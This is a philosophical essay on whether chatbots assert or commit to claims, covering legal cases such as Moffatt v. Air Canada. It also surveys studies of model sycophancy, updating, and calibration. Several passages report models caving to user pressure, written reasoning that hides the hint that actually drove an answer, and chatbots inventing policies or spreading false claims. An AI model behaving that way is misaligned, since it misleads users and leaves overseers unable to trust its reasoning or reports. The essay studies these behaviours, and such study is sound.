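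Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which draws on Haugeland, distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgment*. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers do extremely well. Judgment also requires knowing the difference between a representation and the thing it represents, and deferring to the thing. The sorting machine can reckon that a magnetic reading falls in the range for copper, but the coin itself means nothing to it. Smith concluded that neither deep learning nor any proposal he had seen for improving on it would lead to judgment. Evans asks a similar question about how a machine could defer to the world, but is more hopeful about building one that does.

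Haugeland and Smith point out that a program can detect a conflict between two results without the conflict mattering to the program. Yet someone can be committed to a claim without caring whether it is true. If Ruth tells the museum that a coin is copper, she has committed herself, and the curator can hold her to it, even if she doesn't care what the coin is made of. Haugeland could reply that Ruth cares about getting things right in general, and that someone who had never cared about this would only be making sounds, as the parrot does. That seems right about people, but it shows only that a speaker has to care about truth in general. A critic of machines must still explain what such caring consists of before we can say that no machine has it.

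### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a recent argument that language models are not morally responsible for anything. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires being an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Being such an agent requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. That kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
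4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

*Intrinsic* intentionality is much the same as original intentionality. Keshet's example is a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks that a dog is there. If there were no dog, she would be mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning.

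The argument is about moral responsibility, but its second step would also apply to ordinary claims. If commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, a model that lacks it cannot be committed to the claim that a coin is copper.

That step can be read in two ways. Keshet may mean that a person must have states that are about things before she can commit herself. This is Searle's order of explanation, and Keshet bases his definitions of intentionality on Searle's. On this reading he has given up the idea that commitment grounds content, because commitment already requires content. His position is consistent, since his subject is responsibility and he stays neutral on what intentionality ultimately is, but a follower of Brandom has no reason to accept the step.

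Alternatively, the step may mean only that commitment and intrinsic intentionality always go together. Brandom could accept this, because he thinks taking part in a practice of making commitments is what gives someone's claims their content. But then we could not use the model's lack of intrinsic intentionality to show that it has no commitments, because we would already have to know that it had no commitments in order to know that its states were not about anything in their own right.

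On a commitment theory, the argument depends on whether a model can take what it does as its own. Keshet gives several reasons to think it can't. Sampling a token does not involve endorsing it. Picking at random does not make anyone the author of an act, though it may look like choosing. He argues that the same is true of models that write out their reasoning first, because they produce the reasoning by sampling too, and then select an answer by how likely or how common it is, or by a score that someone else defined.

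Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing. But software can also run a model without randomness, by always taking the most probable token, and the question of whether the model endorses its answer remains the same. A description of Ruth's neurons firing would not mention endorsement either, though she does endorse things. Keshet also says that developers do not use sampling during training, but this is true only of the first stage. In the later stage, they commonly score answers sampled from the model itself. This doesn't make the model an author, but it means that we cannot infer what the model can do from text prediction alone.

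Keshet's best evidence is behavioural. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another. Keshet says it has no capacity to reconcile the two statements or treat either as authoritative. People are inconsistent too, but we can confront them with what they said. Researchers can test whether a model can reconcile its statements when both are in its context window.

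### Replies on behalf of machines

Keshet considers the functionalist objection that a system organised in the right way would have the relevant mental states whatever it was made of. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a fair reply to someone who looks only at behaviour, but most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. They would ask what in a person makes her states meaningful to her, and whether a machine could have something that works the same way.

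Peter Wolfendale, a British philosopher influenced by both Kant and Brandom, defends the possibility of artificial persons. He thinks personhood depends on the capacity to take on commitments and to set and revise one's own goals, which in principle does not require a human body or a human kind of life. One could then answer Haugeland that caring about the truth need not be a feeling. It might consist in giving up a claim when the evidence goes against it, even when keeping it would earn approval, and in being willing to change one's other goals for the same reason.

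This reply's standard is demanding for a machine. Developers set most of a language model's goals through training, and users set the rest. A model that gives up a claim may do so only because training rewarded agreeing with objections. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model keeps its claim when an objection is bad, even if the user is clearly displeased.

A commitment also has to belong to someone whom others can hold to it later. Ruth is still bound on Monday by what she told the museum on Friday, and if she was careless, the curator will trust her less next time. A language model usually begins each conversation with no record of earlier ones, and it may be holding thousands at once. If it undertook a commitment, we would have to decide whether that commitment bound the model, the particular conversation, or the company that runs the model.

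## Whose claim it is when a chatbot states something

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. According to a chatbot on the site, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund within a week, but Air Canada refused.

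The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), records that an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada still argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The airline did not use the phrase "separate legal entity", but Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took its argument to imply that the chatbot was one and was responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission".

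Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had carelessly given misleading information to Moffatt, to whom it owed a duty of care, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two reduced fares would have cost. Moffatt therefore received the refund the chatbot had described, but the award was based on the airline's carelessness rather than on a promise of a refund.

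The airline never told Rivers what kind of chatbot it used, and his reasoning did not depend on the kind. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as a small step from earlier cases in which people were liable for their pre-programmed tools.

Rivers had to decide who should pay, but not who, if anyone, had *claimed* that Moffatt could get a refund. A shop may have to pay a customer who trips on a loose stair, even though no one has claimed anything.

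### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a chatbot makes no claims. They start from Brandom's account of assertion:

1. To assert something is to do something for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines do not assert anything.
4. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a person answers for it.

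Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a self-learning machine causes harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled. Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for the machine, and they call this problem the *testimony gap*.

This seems too strong, since a thermometer can give someone a reason to wear a coat. Sparrow and Flenady address such cases with Brandom's parrot, which squawks "That is red!" at red things. Someone who knows the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, but her reason is her own belief about the parrot, and she has to defend it. If a person had told her the thing was red, she could have used what he said as a premise and referred any challenge to him. A doctor who relies on a machine's diagnosis has no such person to refer a challenge to, and if she answers that the machine said so,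 she offers an excuse rather than a justification.

The doctor doesn't have to understand how the machine works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone with a record of good judgment has watched it work reliably over time. They also warn that people who want to rely on machines may unfairly hold responsible someone who never agreed to vouch for those machines.

On this account, the chatbot was not committed to the claim that Moffatt would get a refund, and Air Canada was committed to it only if it had vouched for the chatbot. Air Canada plausibly did so by offering the chatbot to customers as a source of information about fares.

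### Blame and withdrawal

Sparrow and Flenady point out that most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second premise, and add their own argument for it. They say we can hold something morally responsible only if it makes sense to think of it as feeling remorse and suffering punishment. It must also make sense for us to feel remorse if we have blamed it unjustly. We rely on a wrongdoer's face and tone of voice to tell whether she feels remorse or is merely annoyed at the consequences. If someone said something like a filing cabinet felt remorse, we would have no idea how to check. For the same reason, we could not tell whether we had succeeded in punishing it.

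They admit that this argument is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would serve equally well. But even if machines are not moral agents, the conclusion does not follow, because the two premises concern different kinds of responsibility. A speaker has *discursive responsibility* for a claim if she must either give reasons for it or withdraw it when someone properly challenges it. *Moral responsibility* is being open to blame, punishment or remorse for an act. Brandom's account of assertion requires discursive responsibility, while the argument from remorse concerns moral responsibility.

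To connect the two, Sparrow and Flenady point out that we criticise people for what they claim, sometimes exclude them from later discussions, and punish professionals for serious errors. This shows that making a claim can be morally wrong, but not that only someone open to moral blame can make one. Suppose Ruth, the chemist, carries out every test she reasonably could and says a coin is copper, but the coin is a superb fake. Nobody should blame her, and she has nothing to feel remorse about, but she still has to take back what she said.

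Sparrow and Flenady could reply that Ruth is at least the kind of being we could blame if she had been careless. She is, but it is unclear why her claim depends on that. Brandom's account requires only that other people can take away her entitlement to the claim by no longer accepting it on her word.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, by Löhr, quotes Butlin and Viebahn, who consider a position between these two. On this view, assertion requires that listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think two early language-model systems, LaMDA and Sparrow, fail the third condition because nothing can be bad for a system that has no interests.

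Loss of credibility protects listeners from relying on a careless speaker and gives the speaker a reason to take care. It can protect listeners whether or not the speaker minds. But it makes a speaker more careful only if something connects it to what she says later, which in people is usually their interest in being believed. Training can make a chatbot's false answers less frequent even if the chatbot has no interests. Someone who thinks this is not enough for assertion has to explain why the speaker's own interests matter apart from their effect on what she says.

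However, a chatbot that outputs an apology has not necessarily withdrawn anything. Leighton distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, which is adjusting to norms through learned patterns, from *norm-responsibility*, which is recognising that the norms bind oneself. A model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia will typically apologise and name Canberra if a user corrects it, but it may name Sydney again in a new conversation. Leighton thinks that current models do not treat utterances as their own commitments, do not recognise their own errors, do not give reasons while understanding what reasons are for, and are not open to reactions such as trust and blame.

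Only the last of these involves moral responsibility. The others suggest a better argument for Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion that machines don't assert anything, namely that machines can't defend or withdraw a claim as their own. Keshet's argument that models cannot take their actions as their own also supports this conclusion. Researchers can test whether a machine can defend or withdraw a claim as its own, whereas the argument from remorse implies that no behaviour could show that a machine really felt anything.

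### The company as the speaker

Some philosophers hold that a chatbot is a *proxy*, which speaks for someone else. Löhr quotes Philip Nickel, who wrote in 2013 that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. Löhr also quotes Green and Michel, who hold that text-generating systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them, and that people, groups and corporations are ultimately responsible. On a proxy account, Air Canada itself told Moffatt that a refund was possible and was committed to the truth of that claim. Rivers took a similar view.

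Löhr thinks the proxy account works for simple systems but not for sophisticated ones. He imagines a future Alexa that controls its owner's household devices and keeps learning about her after she buys it. If she orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa says the sun is shining when it isn't, or promises to turn the oven on at six and doesn't, Löhr thinks it would be wrong to hold Amazon responsible, because Amazon could neither predict nor control this and had warned her that Alexa would make mistakes while it learned.

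Yet someone does seem to owe the user something. If Anil tells Ruth that the bank is open on Sundays, he owes it to her in particular, not to the public, that this is true and that he has a good reason for saying it. With Alexa, nobody seems to owe the user this. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or accept that they don't speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. He prefers the first option.

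Löhr's case against the proxy account depends on prediction and control, which matter much more for blame than for commitment. If Ruth's assistant drafts a report and she signs it without reading it, she is committed to what it says. She has to correct its mistakes even though she did not foresee them. Amazon could similarly be committed to Alexa's statement about the weather without deserving blame for it.

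German courts have recently reasoned in much this way. In 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on a chatbot on a medical practice's website. According to the law firm CMS, the chatbot had credited the practice's managing directors with specialist titles that do not exist. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The court said that the practice would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. Rivers had relied on Air Canada's carelessness, but this reasoning does not require anyone to have been careless. The claimant asked for an injunction against the false statements, which is more like a demand to withdraw a claim than a punishment. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new.

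A Munich court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that the summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to subscription traps and fraud. Google said that it had not adopted other people's content as its own, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the system evaluates what it finds and puts it in its own words, so the summaries are new statements by Google. Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?* adds that the judges noted that only Google could correct the system. Löhr stresses that a company doesn't control each of its system's outputs, but the court gave more weight to the company's control of the system itself. Google said it would appeal.

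Companies also withdraw what their chatbots have said. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how a support chatbot at Cursor, which makes programming software, invented a company policy in April 2025, and a co-founder withdrew it in the company's name. The co-founder told all the customers that there was no such policy, whereas an apology from the chatbot would have corrected the mistake in only one conversation.

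The proxy account works less well when a chatbot answers questions unrelated to its company's business. Air Canada had authority over its refund policy, and customers could reasonably take the chatbot to be speaking for the airline. But if someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a poem or an argument against free will, it is hard to believe that the company is committed to every line. A court can still hold the company liable for harm, but that would not mean the company had asserted what the chatbot produced.

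### Make-believe and lesser assertions

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, rejects the proxy account because in an ordinary conversation there is often no identifiable person or company on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. He prefers the view, defended by Fintan Mallory among others, that people who talk with a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe. They treat its output as if a responsible speaker had produced it, much as children treat a stump as a bear. The chatbot asserts things and is committed to them only within the game, and nobody is committed to them outside it.

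This helps explain why it feels natural to thank a chatbot or argue with it. Moffatt, however, spent over 1,600 dollars on flights, partly because of what the chatbot had said. People can learn facts through pretence, but they need a reason to think that what is true in the game is also true outside it. Moffatt's reason was that Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website. So even if users are pretending, we may still have to ask whether the company has vouched for what they learn.

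Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne hold that chatbots make *proto-assertions*. According to Sambrotta, they place chatbots in an intermediate position, like a child learning to talk. A three-year-old who says the shop is open has made a kind of claim, but we don't expect her to defend it as an adult would. If we applied this to the Moffatt case, the chatbot would have been committed to the refund to some degree, but not enough for Moffatt to rely on its word alone. Someone else would have to answer for the rest, as a parent does when a child passes on a message.

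Sambrotta objects that a child partly grasps which inferences are good, whereas a model responds only to statistical norms about which words occur together. But he infers too much about what a model has learned from how developers train it. A model might predict words by keeping track of which statements follow from others, just as Othello-GPT predicted moves by keeping track of the board. The comparison with children still has a problem, because a child learns from being corrected, while correcting a model in one conversation usually has no effect on the next.

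Sambrotta calls a chatbot's outputs *degenerate speech acts* because they have the form of assertions, but no agent undertakes the commitments that normally go with them. Ordinary false or careless claims, by contrast, do commit someone. His view implies that nobody was committed to what Moffatt read, unless the airline had separately adopted it as its own claim.

### Whether the words mean anything

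These accounts all allow that the chatbot's sentence about refunds meant something. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that language models' outputs have no meaning. It argues that the words someone produces on a given occasion have a meaning only if she has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Hattiangadi is a critic of normativism, and the argument does not assume that meaning involves norms.

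Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said was still false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, despite how her listeners understood it. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something about the speaker must determine which one she is using. The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

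Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing like this, for several reasons. Developers train them to predict tokens, and networks of the same design can be trained on proteins or brain scans, with nothing to indicate whether the numbers stand for words. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the cricket bat. This is true only of the initial vector. The network then adjusts each token's vector based on the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. The model's internal states can therefore distinguish the two meanings, though this does not prove that the model has an intention.

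Other philosophers think models can inherit the meanings of words from the people who wrote the training text. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she has heard nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the people she got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. This example shows that a speaker can break with earlier uses of a name, but it takes a further argument to show that keeping the earlier use requires an intention to do so.

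On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, readers give a model's output an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as they might with an ant's trail that happens to spell a sentence. Readers can learn from the output, usually by choosing the interpretation most likely to give them knowledge, but it is not testimony. If Air Canada's chatbot was a language model, on this view it did not say anything to Moffatt, and nobody was committed to the sentence about refunds. The airline could still be at fault for displaying text that customers were bound to misread as information.

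But even if Air Canada's chatbot had no intentions, the airline did. Leighton points out that a system's outputs often carry the communicative aims of the people who build and deploy it. When software at a railway station puts "cancelled" next to a train, the word means that the train is cancelled, even if no employee has thought about that train, because the operator set up the board for passengers to read as ordinary English. Air Canada presumably wanted customers to read its chatbot the same way. Such a general intention wouldn't settle what an ambiguous word like "bat" means in every sentence, but the chatbot's answer about refunds had no ambiguity that mattered.

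### Companies without brains

If Air Canada was committed to the refund, then something without a brain of its own can be committed to a claim. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that talk of what a company says is not always shorthand for what its employees say, because a group sometimes has to take a view that most of its members reject.

Suppose that a museum buys a coin only if it is both copper and Roman, and asks three people to vote.

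| | Is it copper? | Is it Roman? | Is it both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anil | Yes | No | No |
| The curator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each person's own answers are consistent. If the panel has to defend its answers, it cannot report the majority view on every question. It might decide to accept the first two majority answers and whatever follows from them. The panel is then committed to the claim that the coin is both copper and Roman, although two of its three members think it isn't both. If someone later shows that the coin is a modern fake, the panel has to withdraw its claim, and Anil may announce the withdrawal even though he never believed the claim.

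A company also cannot feel remorse, and we cannot read its face. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that its members can, but in this example the panel owes a correction whether or not any particular member feels remorse. The panel needs a way to consider challenges and change its position, so the comparison supports separating discursive responsibility from moral responsibility.

It gives less support to the idea that a chatbot could be committed to what it says. A company can answer for its claims because people inside it understand them, keep records and can still speak for it next year. It also has money, which is why Moffatt could collect $812.02. A legislature could register a chatbot as a legal person and give it a fund to pay damages. Customers could then sue the chatbot, but whether it could answer for its statements would still depend on what it did when a customer challenged them.

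One party can make a statement and another answer for it, as in a case involving xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction that, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, prohibited the company from spreading a false statement that Grok had posted about Campact, a German association. Afterwards, heise tested Grok and reported in *LG Hamburg* that it correctly said that taxes do not fund Campact and mentioned that misinformation about this was circulating. Grok acknowledged that it had spread the claim itself only when asked, and then added that it would "adjust" its responses. The injunction bound xAI, not Grok, and xAI had people who could make sure that the company complied. If a company left chatbots to make, defend and withdraw its statements, a court could still make the company pay, but it would be less clear that anyone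 was answering for what the company said.

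## What language models do when held to what they have said

Researchers have run many experiments on how language models respond when challenged on what they have said, though few set out to study commitment. Brandom's theory suggests five things to look for in a speaker.

- She draws consequences from her claims.
- She notices when her claims conflict.
- She can give reasons for a claim, and the claim really depends on those reasons.
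- When someone challenges her, she defends the claim or withdraws it according to how good the challenge is.
- She keeps track of what other people have committed themselves to.

A machine might do all of these things without being committed to anything, but it would be a poor candidate for commitment if it did none of them. People often fail to do them too, so a model's failures matter most where they differ from people's.

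### When the support for a claim disappears

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tests whether an AI agent's answers change as they should when the evidence behind them changes. The agent responded correctly 92 per cent of the time when the researchers only reworded the evidence, but 69 per cent of the time when they changed its meaning.

In one example, the evidence was that Mara Lin founded a museum and that she was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers deleted her birthplace, the agent replied that the evidence didn't show where the founder was born. An agent trained by another method still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the sentence about her founding the museum.

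These results fit the causal-role view fairly well, since Harman and Block require only that the agent's inferences resemble ours. Brandom would add that an agent that keeps its answer after the evidence for it has gone has no right to the claim, if it is making one at all.

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test. A model collects observations in a game, which then corrects one of them. A good reasoner would revise only the conclusions that depended on that observation. In a companion test, the model has everything it needs to reach the answer and must identify which observations it could have done without. Both tasks resemble what Ruth, the chemist, has to do when a magnet picks up a coin she took to be copper.

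People often make mistakes about what follows from a claim. For example, they are more likely to call an argument valid if they find its conclusion believable, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studies the same bias in models. This bias can't show that models lack beliefs unless it also shows that people lack them.

### Pressure without evidence

*Not One Belief* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which just asking models "Are you sure?" led them to change their answers and made them less accurate. In another study, ChatGPT often failed to defend a correct answer against an invalid argument. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user *sycophancy*.

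More recent models give way selectively. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight models with their reasoning modes switched off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. When the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing the user's answer, excluding those in which it had agreed from the start.

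| Kind of question | What it takes to check the user's answer | Model ends up endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| Established facts | Looking up one fact | 1.3% |
| Easy logic puzzles | One clue | 6.4% |
| Hard logic puzzles | Combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody knows | Impossible, but developers train models not to make up facts | 8.0% |
| Disputed policies | Impossible, but developers train models to stay neutral | 13.1% |
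| The user's personal choices | Impossible, and no such training applies | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, models gave in during 35.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could rarely solve without help, but only 3.5 per cent of those about puzzles they could usually solve. When they held out on easier problems, they often quoted the clue that the user's answer contradicted. With reasoning at its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never gave in on any of them.

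This is good evidence that models can defend a claim for a reason, at least when they can check it. Dennett could also cite it, because defending claims this way makes a model's answers easier to predict from what it seems to believe. Yang and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to human conformity. Someone who can't solve a puzzle may sensibly defer to a person who sounds sure, but people also give in when they can see the right answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of several lines matched another, and went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time. The models faced only one user, so we can't compare the rates directly, but people clearly fail this kind of test too.

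The conversations had only four turns. Yang and colleagues cite work by Philippe Laban and others in which models that went wrong early in a conversation rarely recovered. Holding out against three objections therefore doesn't show that a model can keep its commitments consistent over a long working session.

### Giving way to evidence

A responsible speaker also has to change her mind when the evidence is good. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small open models could keep correct answers under pressure and revise wrong ones when given evidence. If a model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it answered incorrectly, they gave it a note containing relevant evidence.

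Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5 per cent of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 per cent of its mistakes when it was given the evidence. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 17.1 and 53.7 per cent. All four models corrected fewer mistakes when the evidence was presented as the user's own opinion. This may not be a fault, since people also have reason to trust a reference work more than a stranger.

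Other studies found that models shifted in the direction the evidence supported. In *SWAY* (2026), Claude Sonnet answered debatable questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking. It agreed about 42 per cent of the time without evidence, 57 to 59 per cent with supporting evidence and 28 to 32 per cent with opposing evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that every model tested shifted in the direction of the scientific evidence, but by very different amounts.

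It is harder to say what a model should do when it is given a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had seven models write such arguments and then showed them to models that had answered correctly. Qwen3.5 35B gave up its correct answer 17.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 23.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3 per cent. A person who can't find the flaw in an argument may be reasonable to accept it, so not all of these changes are caving in. But a model that accepts such arguments almost every time, as Llama did, is hardly weighing them.

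An objection can also lead a model to reconsider its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that when Qwen3 4B could use up to 1,024 tokens to respond to an objection, it corrected 43 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With at most 96 tokens, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. *Not One Belief*, by contrast, reports that neither objections nor repeated questions repaired wrong answers. The results may differ because the longer replies in Lee's study let the model work through the question again, which helps more with a problem it can reason out than with a fact it can't recall.

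### Reasons that did the work

A model may defend its answer with a reason that played no part in producing it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that someone favours one option. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 open reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it in 39.7 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers.

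These percentages are rough. Young had previously used three methods to classify responses from the same cases, and the results spanned 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look for an argument for an option, and the model might then choose that option because of the argument.

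People also do badly at explaining their own choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

The findings matter most to someone who, like Davidson, thinks a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. They matter less to Brandom. If Ruth first took a coin to be copper because of its colour and later measured its density, she can legitimately defend her claim by citing the density. But she must then treat her claim as depending on that reason, and reconsider the claim if her balance turns out to be broken. So for Brandom, removing a model's stated reason and seeing whether the model keeps its claim would be a better test than asking what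 caused its answer.

### How sure a model sounds

Someone who claims more confidence than her evidence supports misleads people who rely on her. In ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, 15 models answered 200 private questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers scored them by the average of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 80 per cent sure scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and claiming 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

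Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five models did worse than honest guessing. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them older. The models were 88 per cent confident on average and right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. People show the same pattern, so miscalibration doesn't count against machines in particular. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's stated confidence can differ from an estimate of its accuracy that researchers read from its internal states. Representationalists may take the internal estimate as what the model believes, while on Brandom's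 view listeners can still hold a speaker to the confidence she expressed.

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, applies Brandom's idea of entitlement to writing style. Bakhshi compared 75 essays by models with 150 by human experts and non-experts. The models' essays had about twice the density of *performed hesitancy*, wording that sounds uncertain but doesn't identify what is uncertain. The prompt had told the models, but not the human authors, to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may account for some of the difference.

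### Reports of inner states

Keshet argued that machines cannot be responsible because a model cannot take what it does as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to this claim. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal states before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have used its earlier states to determine whether the word was its own.

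People can make mistakes about this too. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

Lindsey also planted concepts in models' internal states and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) discusses the suspicion that models detect only that something is odd, since they can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the planted concept before asking, so nothing in the text revealed it. Under some prompts,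 the answers still carried information about which concept had been planted. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also supports a causal link between internal states and reports.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a state representing pain in a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, but the model reported it barely more often than in comparable control trials. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states is mixed.

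Functionalists and representationalists can count the positive results as evidence for machine minds, because the results show that internal states influence what a model reports about itself. The results give less support to the idea that models take responsibility. In the bread experiment, the model accepted a word as its own because Lindsey had planted the matching state. Kant would compare the model to a person who defends a judgment without knowing that a hypnotist gave it to her.

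### Keeping score on other people

To keep score, a listener has to know what a speaker's evidence entitles her to say. *MuSeToM* (2026) comes close to testing this. Models read about a character who holds a belief and then encounters a new clue, and they predict whether the belief changes. They did better when the clue justified a change than when it was relevant but too weak. In one analysis of cases with weak clues, 49.4 per cent of the models' answers wrongly attributed the new belief to the character, and another 25.9 per cent described the character as uncertain.

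The models seem to have confused relevant evidence with sufficient evidence. But people sometimes jump to conclusions, so it isn't absurd to predict that the character would. Adults also tend to overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share. A closer test of scorekeeping would have a model follow Ruth and Anil's conversation about the varnished coin and state, after each remark, what Ruth is committed to and what she is entitled to.

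A scorekeeper who thinks a speaker is wrong should also be able to tell her so. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models respond to false claims in users' questions in five languages. The models often disagreed in indirect or approving phrases, as polite people do, so a user might not realise that the model had rejected her claim. Even if the model had detected the error, it failed to challenge it clearly.

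### One answer from Claude

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to a single exchange with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. When Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, Claude said these companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort" and recommended regulating them instead.

Muhammad then raised concerns about "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", and asked Claude to reconsider. Claude acknowledged these concerns but still preferred regulation, because that is how governments treat social media and dating apps. Muhammad thinks Claude should have explained why exploiting people's loneliness calls for regulation and not a ban.

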